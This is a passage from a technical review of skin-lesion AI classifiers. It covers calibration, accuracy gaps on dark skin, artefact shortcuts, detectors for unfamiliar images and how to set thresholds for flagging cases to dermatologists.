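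The results for the separate question sets are more mixed than the average. On the easiest set, ECE rose from 15% to 18%, but the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A user would be much better off with the trained model there, despite its worse ECE. On the hardest set, where the model got about a quarter of the answers right, ECE fell from 66% to 18%, but the AUC stayed at about 0.5. Training had lowered the model's confidence on hard questions in general, but its confidence still did not indicate which answers were correct.

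Dolphin and Knowles left out the most capable models of the time because of their cost, and describe their results as a lower bound on what AI can do. Stronger models may well rate their own reliability more accurately. Before putting such a rating on a result page, a clinic would need to test that exact version of the model on lesions with biopsy results, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

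## Tests on stored images: skin tone and other known failures

Until 2022, no public test collection contained biopsy-proven cases of cancer on dark skin, so nobody could use public data to test how well a classifier finds such cancers.

### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Staff usually took the photographs with a clinic smartphone from about six inches away. The collection has 208 images from patients with light skin (phototypes I–II), of which 49 show cancers; 241 from patients with types III–IV, of which 74 show cancers; and 207 from patients with brown or black skin (types V–VI), of which 48 show cancers.

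To compare light and dark skin fairly, the researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin. Both lesions had to have the same diagnosis under the microscope and come from patients of the same sex whose ages were within ten years of each other. They also had to have been diagnosed in the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over the decade. Where no such match existed, the researchers chose a lesion of a similar type and kept the ratio of cancers to benign lesions the same. They did not match lesions on skin types III–IV, so the main comparison leaves that group out.

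They then tested three classifiers: ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a model trained on HAM10000, a public archive of 10,015 dermoscopic images. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph as benign or malignant without seeing the patient, and the majority vote counted as their answer. Each cell in the table gives the result for light skin first and dark skin second.

| | AUC, all lesions | AUC, common conditions only | Sensitivity, all lesions |
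|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 41% / 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 69% / 23% |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 2% / 6% |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 84% / 40% |

On dark skin, DeepDerm ranked lesions no better than chance, and ModelDerm found only 6 of 48 cancers. Results on light skin were poor too. All three models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 on the whole Stanford collection. The dermatologists also missed far more cancers on dark skin. (The article's text gives their sensitivity as 72% and 59%, but only the table's 84% and 40% fit the reported p-value.)

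The matching left a difference in how common the cancers were. Common kinds such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest were rare kinds, which include Kaposi sarcoma and lymphomas of the skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the rare conditions, the difference in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists but remained for the other two models. Some of the original gap therefore came from rare cancers rather than dark skin. It is hard to say how much, because the 95% confidence interval for ModelDerm's AUC of 0.70 is wide, from 0.57 to 0.82.

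Even for common conditions, the dermatologists found 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. Their AUCs were equal, so they ranked lesions equally well in both groups, but they were less willing to call a lesion malignant on dark skin and raised fewer false alarms there. ModelDerm showed the same pattern, with a sensitivity of 45% on light skin and 25% on dark skin. A lower threshold for dark skin would catch some of these missed cancers.

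Finally, the researchers fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model by training them further on 60% of the Stanford collection. They used another 20% to choose the best version and the remaining 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and the HAM10000 model's to 0.74 and 0.77. Three training methods meant to even out performance across groups had not helped when the researchers applied them to DeepDerm's original training images. The new images therefore made the difference, and poor performance on dark skin is not inevitable. But the test images came from the same clinics as the new training images, and each test split contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, so the result might not carry over to another hospital.

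### Results for newer models

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 still find worse performance on dark skin, but the size of the gap varies and some developers report no gap. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for phototypes I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. Their rules allowed them to infer skin tone from geography where a study didn't record it, for example by treating patients in Taiwan as types III–IV. The pooled figure may therefore be weak evidence of performance on black skin.

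General-purpose models have the same weakness. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) used 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found lower sensitivity and specificity for melanoma in types III–VI than in types I–II. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 656 Stanford photographs, asking for three ranked diagnoses. An answer scored 3 points if the correct diagnosis was first, 2 if it was second, 1 if it was third and 0 if it was missing. For cancers, Gemini averaged 2.10 on light skin and 0.65 on dark skin, and ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69.

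These scores probably overstate the effect of skin tone. The dark-skin group contains many more rare cancers, and the scoring required the exact diagnosis, which is harder to name when the disease is rare. Both models also raised many false alarms. When any cancer among the three diagnoses counted as a positive result, specificity was 23% for Gemini and 43% for ChatGPT. Both models now have newer versions, which may perform differently.

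Bhagwat and colleagues also tested giving the model the patient's phototype. The correct phototype didn't significantly improve accuracy. When they gave ChatGPT the opposite phototype, such as V–VI for a light-skinned patient, it dropped the correct cancer from its list for ten images and added it for two. A designer who wants users to enter a phototype would need to check that the entry improves the result and that a wrong entry does little harm.

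The gap can also change with the prompt. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved OpenFlamingo's performance on dark skin and worsened it on light skin. OpenFlamingo is an open model that takes both text and images. Earlier researchers had seen the same shift in GPT-4o. A test result for a general-purpose model therefore applies only to the prompt and version tested.

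By contrast, *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024) reports robust performance across skin tones for PanDerm, a large model trained on many kinds of skin images. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy for a similar model across all six phototypes. Both claims come from the models' developers. In an independent study, *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues enrolled 796 patients at two US centres. Contrary to the usual pattern, ModelDerm was right for 78% of lesions on types III–VI and 59% on types I–II. Much of that difference came from the mix of benign and malignant lesions. The F1 scores, which allow better for such differences, were 0.57 and 0.53 respectively. Only 17% of the patients had type III skin or darker.

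The evidence justifies treating poor performance on dark skin as a known failure of any skin-lesion classifier until its developer shows otherwise, but it does not support a single figure for how much worse current specialised models perform on dark skin.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A developer who finds a performance gap between skin tones needs to know its cause, because different causes need different remedies. Likely causes are too few training images of dark skin, wrong labels on those images, a different mix of diseases, and differences in lighting or photography.

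The mainstream collections contain few images of dark skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* notes that phototypes IV–VI are significantly underrepresented in both HAM10000 and the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the field's main contests. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* tests the effect of this imbalance directly by training models on equal numbers of lighter and darker images and checking whether a performance gap remains. Fine-tuning on the Stanford images is a less specific test because they added dark skin, rare diseases and clinic phone photographs all at once, and any of the three may have contributed to the improvement.

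Dermatologists can make errors when they label training images by eye. If they miss more cancers on dark skin, the model learns to call those cancers benign. Developers can check for this by comparing the labels with biopsy results in each skin-tone group, as Daneshjou and colleagues did. Label errors can't be the only cause, though. Biopsies confirmed every cancer in HAM10000, yet the model trained on it still ranked lesions less accurately on dark skin.

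To separate the effect of skin tone from that of the mix of diseases, testers compare light and dark skin within the same diagnoses. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested the two factors separately. They trained a simple classifier on the features that each of four image models extracted, without changing the models themselves. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct answers averaged over the categories so that common ones don't dominate. For a model trained on skin cancers, balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar cancer images to 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that the model hadn't seen. On the Stanford images, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest.

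Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone, which agrees with what Rikhye and colleagues found in San Francisco. This conclusion is reasonable for a tool that has to name rashes absent from its training data, but it matters less for a cancer classifier in a clinic that uses it only on suspicious moles. A gap of 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst groups would also be serious there if it were real, but the test can't establish that it is. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone would produce some gap.

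Lighting and photography are easier to isolate, because testers can change them in an image and keep everything else the same. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, added blur, colour shifts and lighting changes to dermoscopic images in measured steps and recorded how accuracy changed. In the Stanford study, dermatologists' ratings of photo quality didn't differ significantly between light and dark skin, so poor photographs are an unlikely explanation there. But the ratings might miss subtler problems, such as the difficulty of showing redness on dark skin.

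*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) cuts out each lesion and places it unchanged on synthetic skin of a different tone. If the diagnosis changes, the classifier must be using the background as evidence, perhaps because one diagnosis appeared more often on light skin in its training images. Retraining on these altered images reduced the errors caused by the background to about a quarter of their previous level without loss of accuracy. The method can't reproduce how a melanoma itself looks different on dark skin, so a model that passes this test may still miss melanomas there.

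### Measuring skin tone

All these comparisons depend on how researchers sort patients by skin tone, and most use the Fitzpatrick scale, despite its poor match with measured colour. Bhagwat and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the scale's original purpose of recording how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* also reports doubts, raised in comparative studies, about whether the scale gives repeatable results. Researchers often assign the type from a chart or a photograph and then merge neighbouring types, which hides any difference between brown skin (V) and black skin (VI).

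Errors in sorting images by skin tone usually make the gap in detection rates look smaller. Suppose a tool finds 90% of melanomas on light skin and 70% on dark skin. If a quarter of the melanomas labelled as dark-skin cases are actually from patients with light skin, the tool will seem to find 75% of melanomas on dark skin.

The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten colour swatches from very light to very dark. A rater picks the one closest to the patient's skin. The scale describes appearance directly and distinguishes darker tones more finely. Ratings from photographs still depend on the lighting, so the same arm may match one swatch in a bright room and another in a dim one. A developer can avoid that by having staff rate the skin in person, or measure it with a colour meter, when they take the photograph. Most existing collections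 have only Fitzpatrick types, so comparisons with older tests will need both scales for some years.

### Ink, rulers and other shortcuts

Doctors draw around suspicious lesions in ink and lay rulers beside those they want to measure. Ink and rulers therefore appear more often next to cancers, and a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of cancer. Attia and Mukherjee cite an extreme case in which researchers erased the lesions from the training images. The resulting classifier had only the background to learn from, but it still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

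Janizek and colleagues found that their multimodal model associated blue and purple ink with malignancy, and confirmed this by adding ink marks to pictures of plain skin. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier work in which a model rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when they had skin markings beside them, and its specificity dropped significantly. On the Stanford images, DeepDerm was right less often when markings were present (correlation −0.20), but the accuracy of ModelDerm and the HAM10000 model was almost unrelated to markings. The dark-skin images had fewer markings, so ink doesn't explain DeepDerm's worse results on those images.

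Developers can now test for these shortcuts more easily. *DermArtifactDB* labels public dermoscopic images for seven kinds of artefact: hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) marks ink, rulers, hair and dark corners in the training images from the 2019 ISIC contest, which developers have used to train many skin-lesion models. In the running example, a nurse could wipe off ink and remove the ruler before taking the photograph, if the page or the training includes that instruction.

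### Body sites, unusual lesions and phone photographs

The most detailed list of failures comes from a German study by Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. They tested ADAE, the contest-winning melanoma classifier, on suspicious lesions that doctors at university hospitals photographed and then removed. They set its threshold on images from one hospital and tested it on 1,571 lesions from seven others.

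| Lesions | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 653 | 92% | 67% |
| 3–6 mm across | 62 | 73% | 71% |
| Over 15 mm across | 239 | 96% | 44% |
| Palms and soles | 11 | 91% | 39% |
| One outlying hospital | 39 | 90% | 33% |

ADAE makes different kinds of errors on different groups of lesions. It missed more than a quarter of the melanomas between 3 and 6 mm across. On palms and soles, it found 10 of 11 melanomas but raised false alarms for 11 of 18 benign lesions, while the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 78% on these sites. Lesions without pigment were a more serious problem, with a sensitivity of 38% (consistent with finding 3 of 8 melanomas), compared with 93% for pigmented lesions. A physician who reads only "less accurate on small lesions and on the soles" won't know to be suspicious of negative results for small lesions and positive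 results for lesions on the soles.

At the outlying hospital, patients were somewhat older, and larger lesions and unpigmented lesions were more common. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that these differences explain the poor result, but 66 lesions were too few to prove it. The study excluded lesions under the nails, so it provides no evidence about them.

Classifiers also fail on diagnoses missing from their training images. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 ISIC contest. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice, and unfamiliar diagnoses were especially difficult. A classifier has to choose from its own list of diagnoses, so it will misname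 any disease that isn't on the list unless a separate check catches the image first.

Changing the type of photograph can reduce performance even more. The HAM10000 model was trained only on dermoscopic images, and it found just 6% of cancers in the Stanford phone photographs, compared with 68% in its own test images. It called nearly everything benign. Its AUC of 0.67 shows that it could still rank the lesions to some extent, but the old threshold had become useless. DeepDerm's sensitivity for cancer also varied with distance. It was 17% when Chiou and colleagues photographed lesions from 30 cm, 30% from 15 cm and 37% through a dermoscope. In the running example, a nurse who forgets to attach the lens could therefore get a confident "benign" for a melanoma.

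### Physicians and AI on 1,117 cases

Julien Anriot and colleagues published a broader comparison in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. They used 1,117 cases with the uneven image quality of ordinary practice and deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. Each case had a clinical photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 652 physicians and three AI systems sorted the lesions into nine diagnostic categories.

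| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and history | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

PanDerm did better than beginners and slightly worse than the most experienced dermatologists. Giving it more information made it less accurate, and the researchers attributed part of the drop to clinical photographs that were more complex than those in its training data. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a second photograph or the patient's history will improve a tool.

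The image-only version had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94% on the simpler task of classifying lesions as benign or malignant. Balanced accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so its sensitivity was about 70%, which means it missed about three in ten cancers. That would be unacceptable for deciding who gets an urgent referral. Given its AUC of 0.91, a lower threshold would probably catch many more cancers but also cause more false alarms. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

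Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that both versions of PanDerm missed some cancers, including acral melanomas, which grow on the palms and soles and under the nails. Most patients in the study had European ancestry, and few had dark skin. The study is good evidence about difficult lesions on light skin, but it can't confirm the developers' claim that PanDerm works equally well on all skin tones.

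### What a maker can claim from a test

A test on stored images can support a claim that gives the result, its confidence interval, the group of patients and the setting. Based on the German study, the maker of ADAE could write that the tool found 602 of 653 melanomas (92%, 95% confidence interval 90% to 94%) among suspicious lesions that dermatologists at seven university hospitals chose to remove. The study doesn't support the much broader claim that the tool "detects 92% of melanomas", which leaves out the patients and setting.

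Reporting accuracy without the setting can badly mislead users. In the two US centres that Chiou and colleagues studied, ADAE's sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 13%, compared with a specificity of 67% in Germany. The German researchers had used local images to set a new threshold, and the American lesions included many more that were neither moles nor melanomas. A physician who had read only the German figure would have expected far fewer false alarms in the US centres.

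Claims about small groups need even more care. Heinlein and colleagues found no significant association between ADAE's performance and skin type, but they had only three lesions on type V skin and two on type VI, and left these out of the calculation. A table of results could still give ADAE's sensitivity on type V skin as 100%, because ADAE found the only melanoma in that group. The 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. On type IV skin, ADAE found all nine melanomas, and the interval for nine out of nine is 66% to 100%.

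Tests on larger groups can also miss a dangerous difference. Suppose a tool misses 5% of melanomas on light skin and 20% on dark skin, and the maker tests it on 400 melanomas from light-skinned patients and 10 from dark-skinned ones. On average it will miss 20 of the 400 and 2 of the 10. By the usual statistical test, the difference would be significant only if the tool missed at least 3 of the 10, which would happen in about a third of such studies. In the other two-thirds, the maker could truthfully report "no significant difference by skin tone", even though the tool misses melanomas four times as often on dark skin.

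To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 5% of melanomas on dark skin, a maker would need to test it on at least 59 of them without a miss. With one miss, the number rises to 93. The Stanford collection has 48 cancers of all kinds on types V and VI, so a maker would have to combine cases from several hospitals. A maker that has tested fewer should publish its counts, such as "9 of 9 melanomas on type IV skin; 1 of 1 on type V; none tested on type VI".

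## Tests of detectors for unfamiliar images

A classifier gives a diagnosis for any image, even a photo of a carpet uploaded by mistake. To catch such images, developers add a *detector*, a separate check that scores how much a new image differs from the training images. If the score passes a threshold, the page shows an uncertainty flag or withholds the prediction.

### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images

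An image can be hard to judge even if the training set contains many like it. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) separates two reasons for withholding a prediction: the case lies close to the boundary between two classes (*ambiguity rejection*), or it lies far from the training data (*novelty rejection*). The user needs a different message for each.

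| Photograph | Reason for doubt | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline mole | Familiar but ambiguous | "This could be a harmless mole or a melanoma. Another photograph is unlikely to settle it." |
| Dark streak under a nail | No nails in the training images | "We have not tested this tool on nails. Refer to a dermatologist." |
| Blurred lesion | Missing detail | "The photograph is blurred. Please take another." |
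| Rare skin cancer | Disease absent from training | "This image is unlike those we used to develop the tool. A dermatologist should assess the lesion." |
| Carpet | No lesion | "No skin lesion found. Check that this is the right picture." |

The nail photo doesn't need a detector, because the nurse can enter the body site and the page can reject the photo before the classifier runs. The rare cancer is the hardest to detect, since it may look much like a common disease.

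Ambiguity is common in dermatology. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) built prediction sets, the lists of possible diagnoses described earlier, for skin conditions on which experts often disagreed. Accounting for that disagreement increased the average list from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), most lists for images from the ISIC archive had one or two diagnoses, while most lists for another collection, ASAN, had several. The ASAN lesions may have been more ambiguous or less familiar to the model, but a user couldn't tell which from the lists alone.

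### How detectors work

The simplest detector flags an image if the classifier's highest probability, or top score, is low. It would probably flag a lesion with 48% for a harmless mole, 45% for melanoma and 7% for everything else. But a low top score can't distinguish an ambiguous lesion from an unfamiliar one, and an unfamiliar image can get a high top score. A photo of carpet may get 95% if its texture pushes one logit well above the others.

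Developers can also train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same photographs but start from different random settings, and measure how much their answers differ. Suppose five networks give a lesion melanoma probabilities of 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%. All five rate it as borderline. If they give another image 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the wide spread suggests that the training images didn't determine how to classify it. An ensemble can therefore separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity in principle, but networks that learned from the same photographs may all make the same mistake.

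Distance-based detectors use the network's *internal features*, a list of numbers that it computes from the photograph before it computes the logits. Similar lesions should have similar features. In the nearest-neighbour version, the score is the distance from the new image to, say, the tenth-closest training image. The *Mahalanobis distance* instead compares the new image with the average training image for each diagnosis and takes the smallest result:

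score = minimum over diagnoses c of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))

z stands for the features of the new image and μ(c) for the average features of diagnosis c. Σ describes how much the features of training images with the same diagnosis vary. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in features that vary a lot. If two features vary independently, one typically by 10 units and the other by 1, a 5-unit difference adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

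The reliability score that Ventura and colleagues showed to lay people also uses nearest neighbours. *SkinSplain*, by Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, describes how it is calculated. A neural network processes a photograph in a series of layers, and their program finds the nearest training images in each layer. It then measures the photograph's consistency across the layers and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 10. In the published method that they adapted, consistency means that the neighbours' diagnoses match the predicted one. If nearly all the neighbours are melanomas in every layer, a melanoma prediction gets a high score.

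Katzke and colleagues present a low reliability score as a sign that the image differs from the training data. But a borderline mole could also get a low score, because its neighbours would include both moles and melanomas, even if all of them were very close. The score therefore seems to mix doubt about whether the image is familiar with doubt about the diagnosis. Katzke and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for the classifier but don't report how well the score detects unfamiliar images. They could test this easily with images of other skin diseases, which should all get low scores because they trained the classifier only on moles and melanomas.

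Another approach adds a "none of these" class and trains the classifier on example images that belong in it. Roy and colleagues did this for skin conditions in 2022, using images of rare diseases as the examples. Developers have to find such examples, and the classifier may still fail on kinds of unfamiliar images that they didn't think of.

### Detection results

The usual measure of a detector is again the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Pictures like the carpet should be easy to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that even chest X-rays can end up in systems meant for photographs of the retina and suggests that telling such images apart may be fairly simple. Success with these images is weak evidence that a detector will catch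 a rare cancer.

A better test uses several levels of difficulty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to rebuild each image from its features, assuming it would do this less well for unfamiliar images. They tested this on retinal scans and blood cells, with three kinds of unfamiliar image: images of the same classes from another source, images of classes absent from training, and chest X-rays. The maker of a skin-lesion classifier could do the same with photographs from another clinic, diseases absent from training, and unrelated pictures, such as carpets.

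*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) reports the worst recent result for skin images. Tran tested eight detectors on 13 versions of a classifier trained to diagnose skin lesions from ISIC images. The detectors had to separate new ISIC images from the smartphone photographs in PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian collection. Their average AUCs were between 0.39 and 0.45, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detectors tended to rate the smartphone photographs as more typical than the new ISIC images.

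The way the classifiers were built may explain this. To make a classifier work with any camera, developers can train it to produce features that don't indicate where a photograph came from. Tran's classifiers had been trained this way on the same Brazilian photographs. Simple programs trained on labelled examples could still use the features to separate the two collections, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81, so the features contained some information about the source that the detectors couldn't use. Distance-based detectors averaged 0.83 with one ordinary classifier, but that classifier also had a different design and far more features, so the comparison doesn't prove that the special training caused the failure. Developers who use such training should still retest their detector on the kinds of photographs included in that training.

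Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers on skin images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether each detector could pick out images with ink or a small colour chart. The table gives AUCs for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Red, orange or yellow chart | Green, blue, black or grey chart |
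|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Extra outlier class | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was close in colour to a skin lesion. This is surprising because green ink looks less like a lesion than red ink does. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink and chart colour mostly affected features that already varied a lot among the training images. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in those features, so a detector that uses it can miss a colour that would be obvious to a person. These misses matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

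The figures also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the table gives each detector's result with the settings that worked best. A developer can't choose settings that way for odd images that haven't arrived yet. The extra outlier class, however, was at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it on everyday photographs that looked nothing like ink on skin.

A detector that works well for one kind of unfamiliar image may be useless for another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that searches every layer of the network for unusual activity. It separated ordinary clinical photographs from the classifier's usual dermoscopic images with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.74 when the classifier's highest class probability was used instead. But for two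 kinds of lesion left out of training, the detector's AUCs were only 0.48 and 0.40, compared with 0.81 and 0.73 using the highest class probability. Makers who claim that a tool "detects unfamiliar images" should therefore say which kinds they have tested.

### Setting the threshold for a flag

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.86 on the ISIC-4 skin-image collection. If its other measure is defined in the usual way, a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images through unflagged also lets through 56% of unfamiliar ones. On Skin40, another skin-image collection, the AUC was 0.73 and such a threshold lets through 74% of unfamiliar images.

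Suppose a clinic uses a detector as good as the one for ISIC-4 on 1,000 photographs, 20 of them unfamiliar. The first row of the table follows from the reported figures. The other rows assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images form bell curves of equal width, which fits both reported figures well.

| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images caught | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
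|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 of 20 | 49 | 16% |
| 20% | 15 of 20 | 196 | 7% |
| 41% | 18 of 20 | 402 | 4% |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses more than half of the unfamiliar images, and five out of six flags are still false. Most flags are false because unfamiliar images are rare, and the tool's positive predictive value is low for the same reason: few lesions have the condition it is meant to detect. If 250 of the 1,000 photographs were unfamiliar, the first threshold would give 110 correct flags and 38 false ones, so 74% of the flags would be correct. NICE's figure of about 25% of lesions outside the tool's permitted use suggests that such a rate is possible if nobody screens the photographs first. But staff would catch many of those lesions more reliably than the detector, which would miss 140 of the 250.

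Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two common ways to set a threshold. Developers can fix the highest acceptable error rate among the predictions the tool gives, then have it give as many as possible. Or they can fix the share of cases that must get a prediction, called the *coverage*, and minimize the error rate among those predictions. The second approach suits a clinic whose dermatologists have time for only a limited number of extra cases. Either way, developers should choose the threshold using images that they didn't use in training.

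The right setting also depends on what the flag does. If it only adds a warning to a page that a dermatologist will review anyway, 49 false flags in 1,000 may be acceptable, although staff may stop reading a warning that is usually wrong. If the flag makes the tool withhold its prediction, the user loses a result with every false flag, and that result was probably as good as the tool's others.

### Flags and skin tone

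Most training collections contain few dark-skinned patients, so a detector for unfamiliar images might help catch errors on dark skin. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) offers some support for this. In most of its comparisons, classifiers were more accurate for skin colours that were common in the training images, so an image's distance from the training images might predict some of the errors.

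A classifier can also be wrong about images that look familiar. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined a model that recognises visual signs such as redness. Among images of the same disease, the people who labelled them had recorded redness much less often on dark skin than on light skin (odds ratio 0.17). The model showed a similar pattern on new images (odds ratio 0.25), although it wasn't given the patients' skin type. If the training set contains wrongly labelled images of dark skin, a new photograph of dark skin may resemble them closely enough that a detector doesn't flag it. A detector that gives little weight to colour, as many did in the ink tests, could also fail to flag dark skin, though Anthony and colleagues didn't test this.

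A detector can also have the opposite problem and flag images of dark skin too often. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar images from 900 light-skinned patients and 15% of those from 100 dark-skinned patients. The overall rate is 6%, which looks harmless, but patients with dark skin lose their predictions three times as often, including some that would have been correct.

Kim and colleagues measured detection separately for light, intermediate and dark skin. In 13 of 18 comparisons, detectors were better at picking out unfamiliar images when the skin was dark. Dark-skinned patients were better protected if the detectors responded to the unfamiliar disease. But if the detectors responded to the skin itself, they would also flag familiar diseases on dark skin, and the study didn't measure how often this happened. The largest differences came from the two diseases left out of training, which had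 only 10 and 9 images of dark skin. The differences were small in the collection of clinical photographs, which had 326 images of dark skin. There, the AUC for the highest class probability was 0.76 on light skin and 0.73 on dark skin, and the AUC for the best detector was 0.89 on light skin and 0.92 on dark skin.

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* comes closer to measuring how unequally images are flagged across skin tones. It used an automatic check for images whose labels might be wrong. For hypopigmentation (unusually pale skin), the check flagged images of dark skin 3.1 to 3.4 times as often as images of light skin. For redness, the ratio was 1.3 to 1.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. These ratios show how unequal automatic flags can be, but they don't apply directly to an uncertainty flag because the check was for labelling errors rather than unfamiliar images.

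Prediction sets can create a similar inequality. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) built lists drawn from 114 skin conditions and meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The average difference in list length between phototypes was 3.5 conditions with one cut-off for everyone and 9.7 with a separate cut-off for each phototype. The separate cut-offs reduced the average difference in how often the lists contained the correct condition only from 2.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The lists were longest for types I and VI. Lu and colleagues suggest that type VI had long lists because it made up only about 4% of the images. A page that flagged every patient with a long list would flag people with the darkest skin especially often.

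A developer should therefore report, for each skin-tone group, how often the detector flags images that the classifier gets right and what share of the classifier's errors it flags. Where testing has already shown poor performance on dark skin, a fixed rule is safer than a detector. For example, NICE recommends professional review for patients with black or brown skin, and this rule applies even if the detector gives the photograph a low score.

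### Sending low-confidence cases to a human

Developers often propose that a tool handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a specialist. This is safer only if the tool's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence cases. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that errors were often not concentrated in this way for intensive-care patients.

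In one study, researchers used hospital records and chest X-rays to train models that estimated the probability of 25 conditions. They then removed the most uncertain predictions, a few at a time, and measured performance on the rest. Performance should have improved if the models were most uncertain about the cases they were more likely to get wrong. But for the main model, which combined records and X-rays, the AUC was 0.74 with all cases included and averaged 0.71 across the different amounts removed. The results of removing uncertain predictions were worst for conditions that the model rated as unlikely even in patients who had them.

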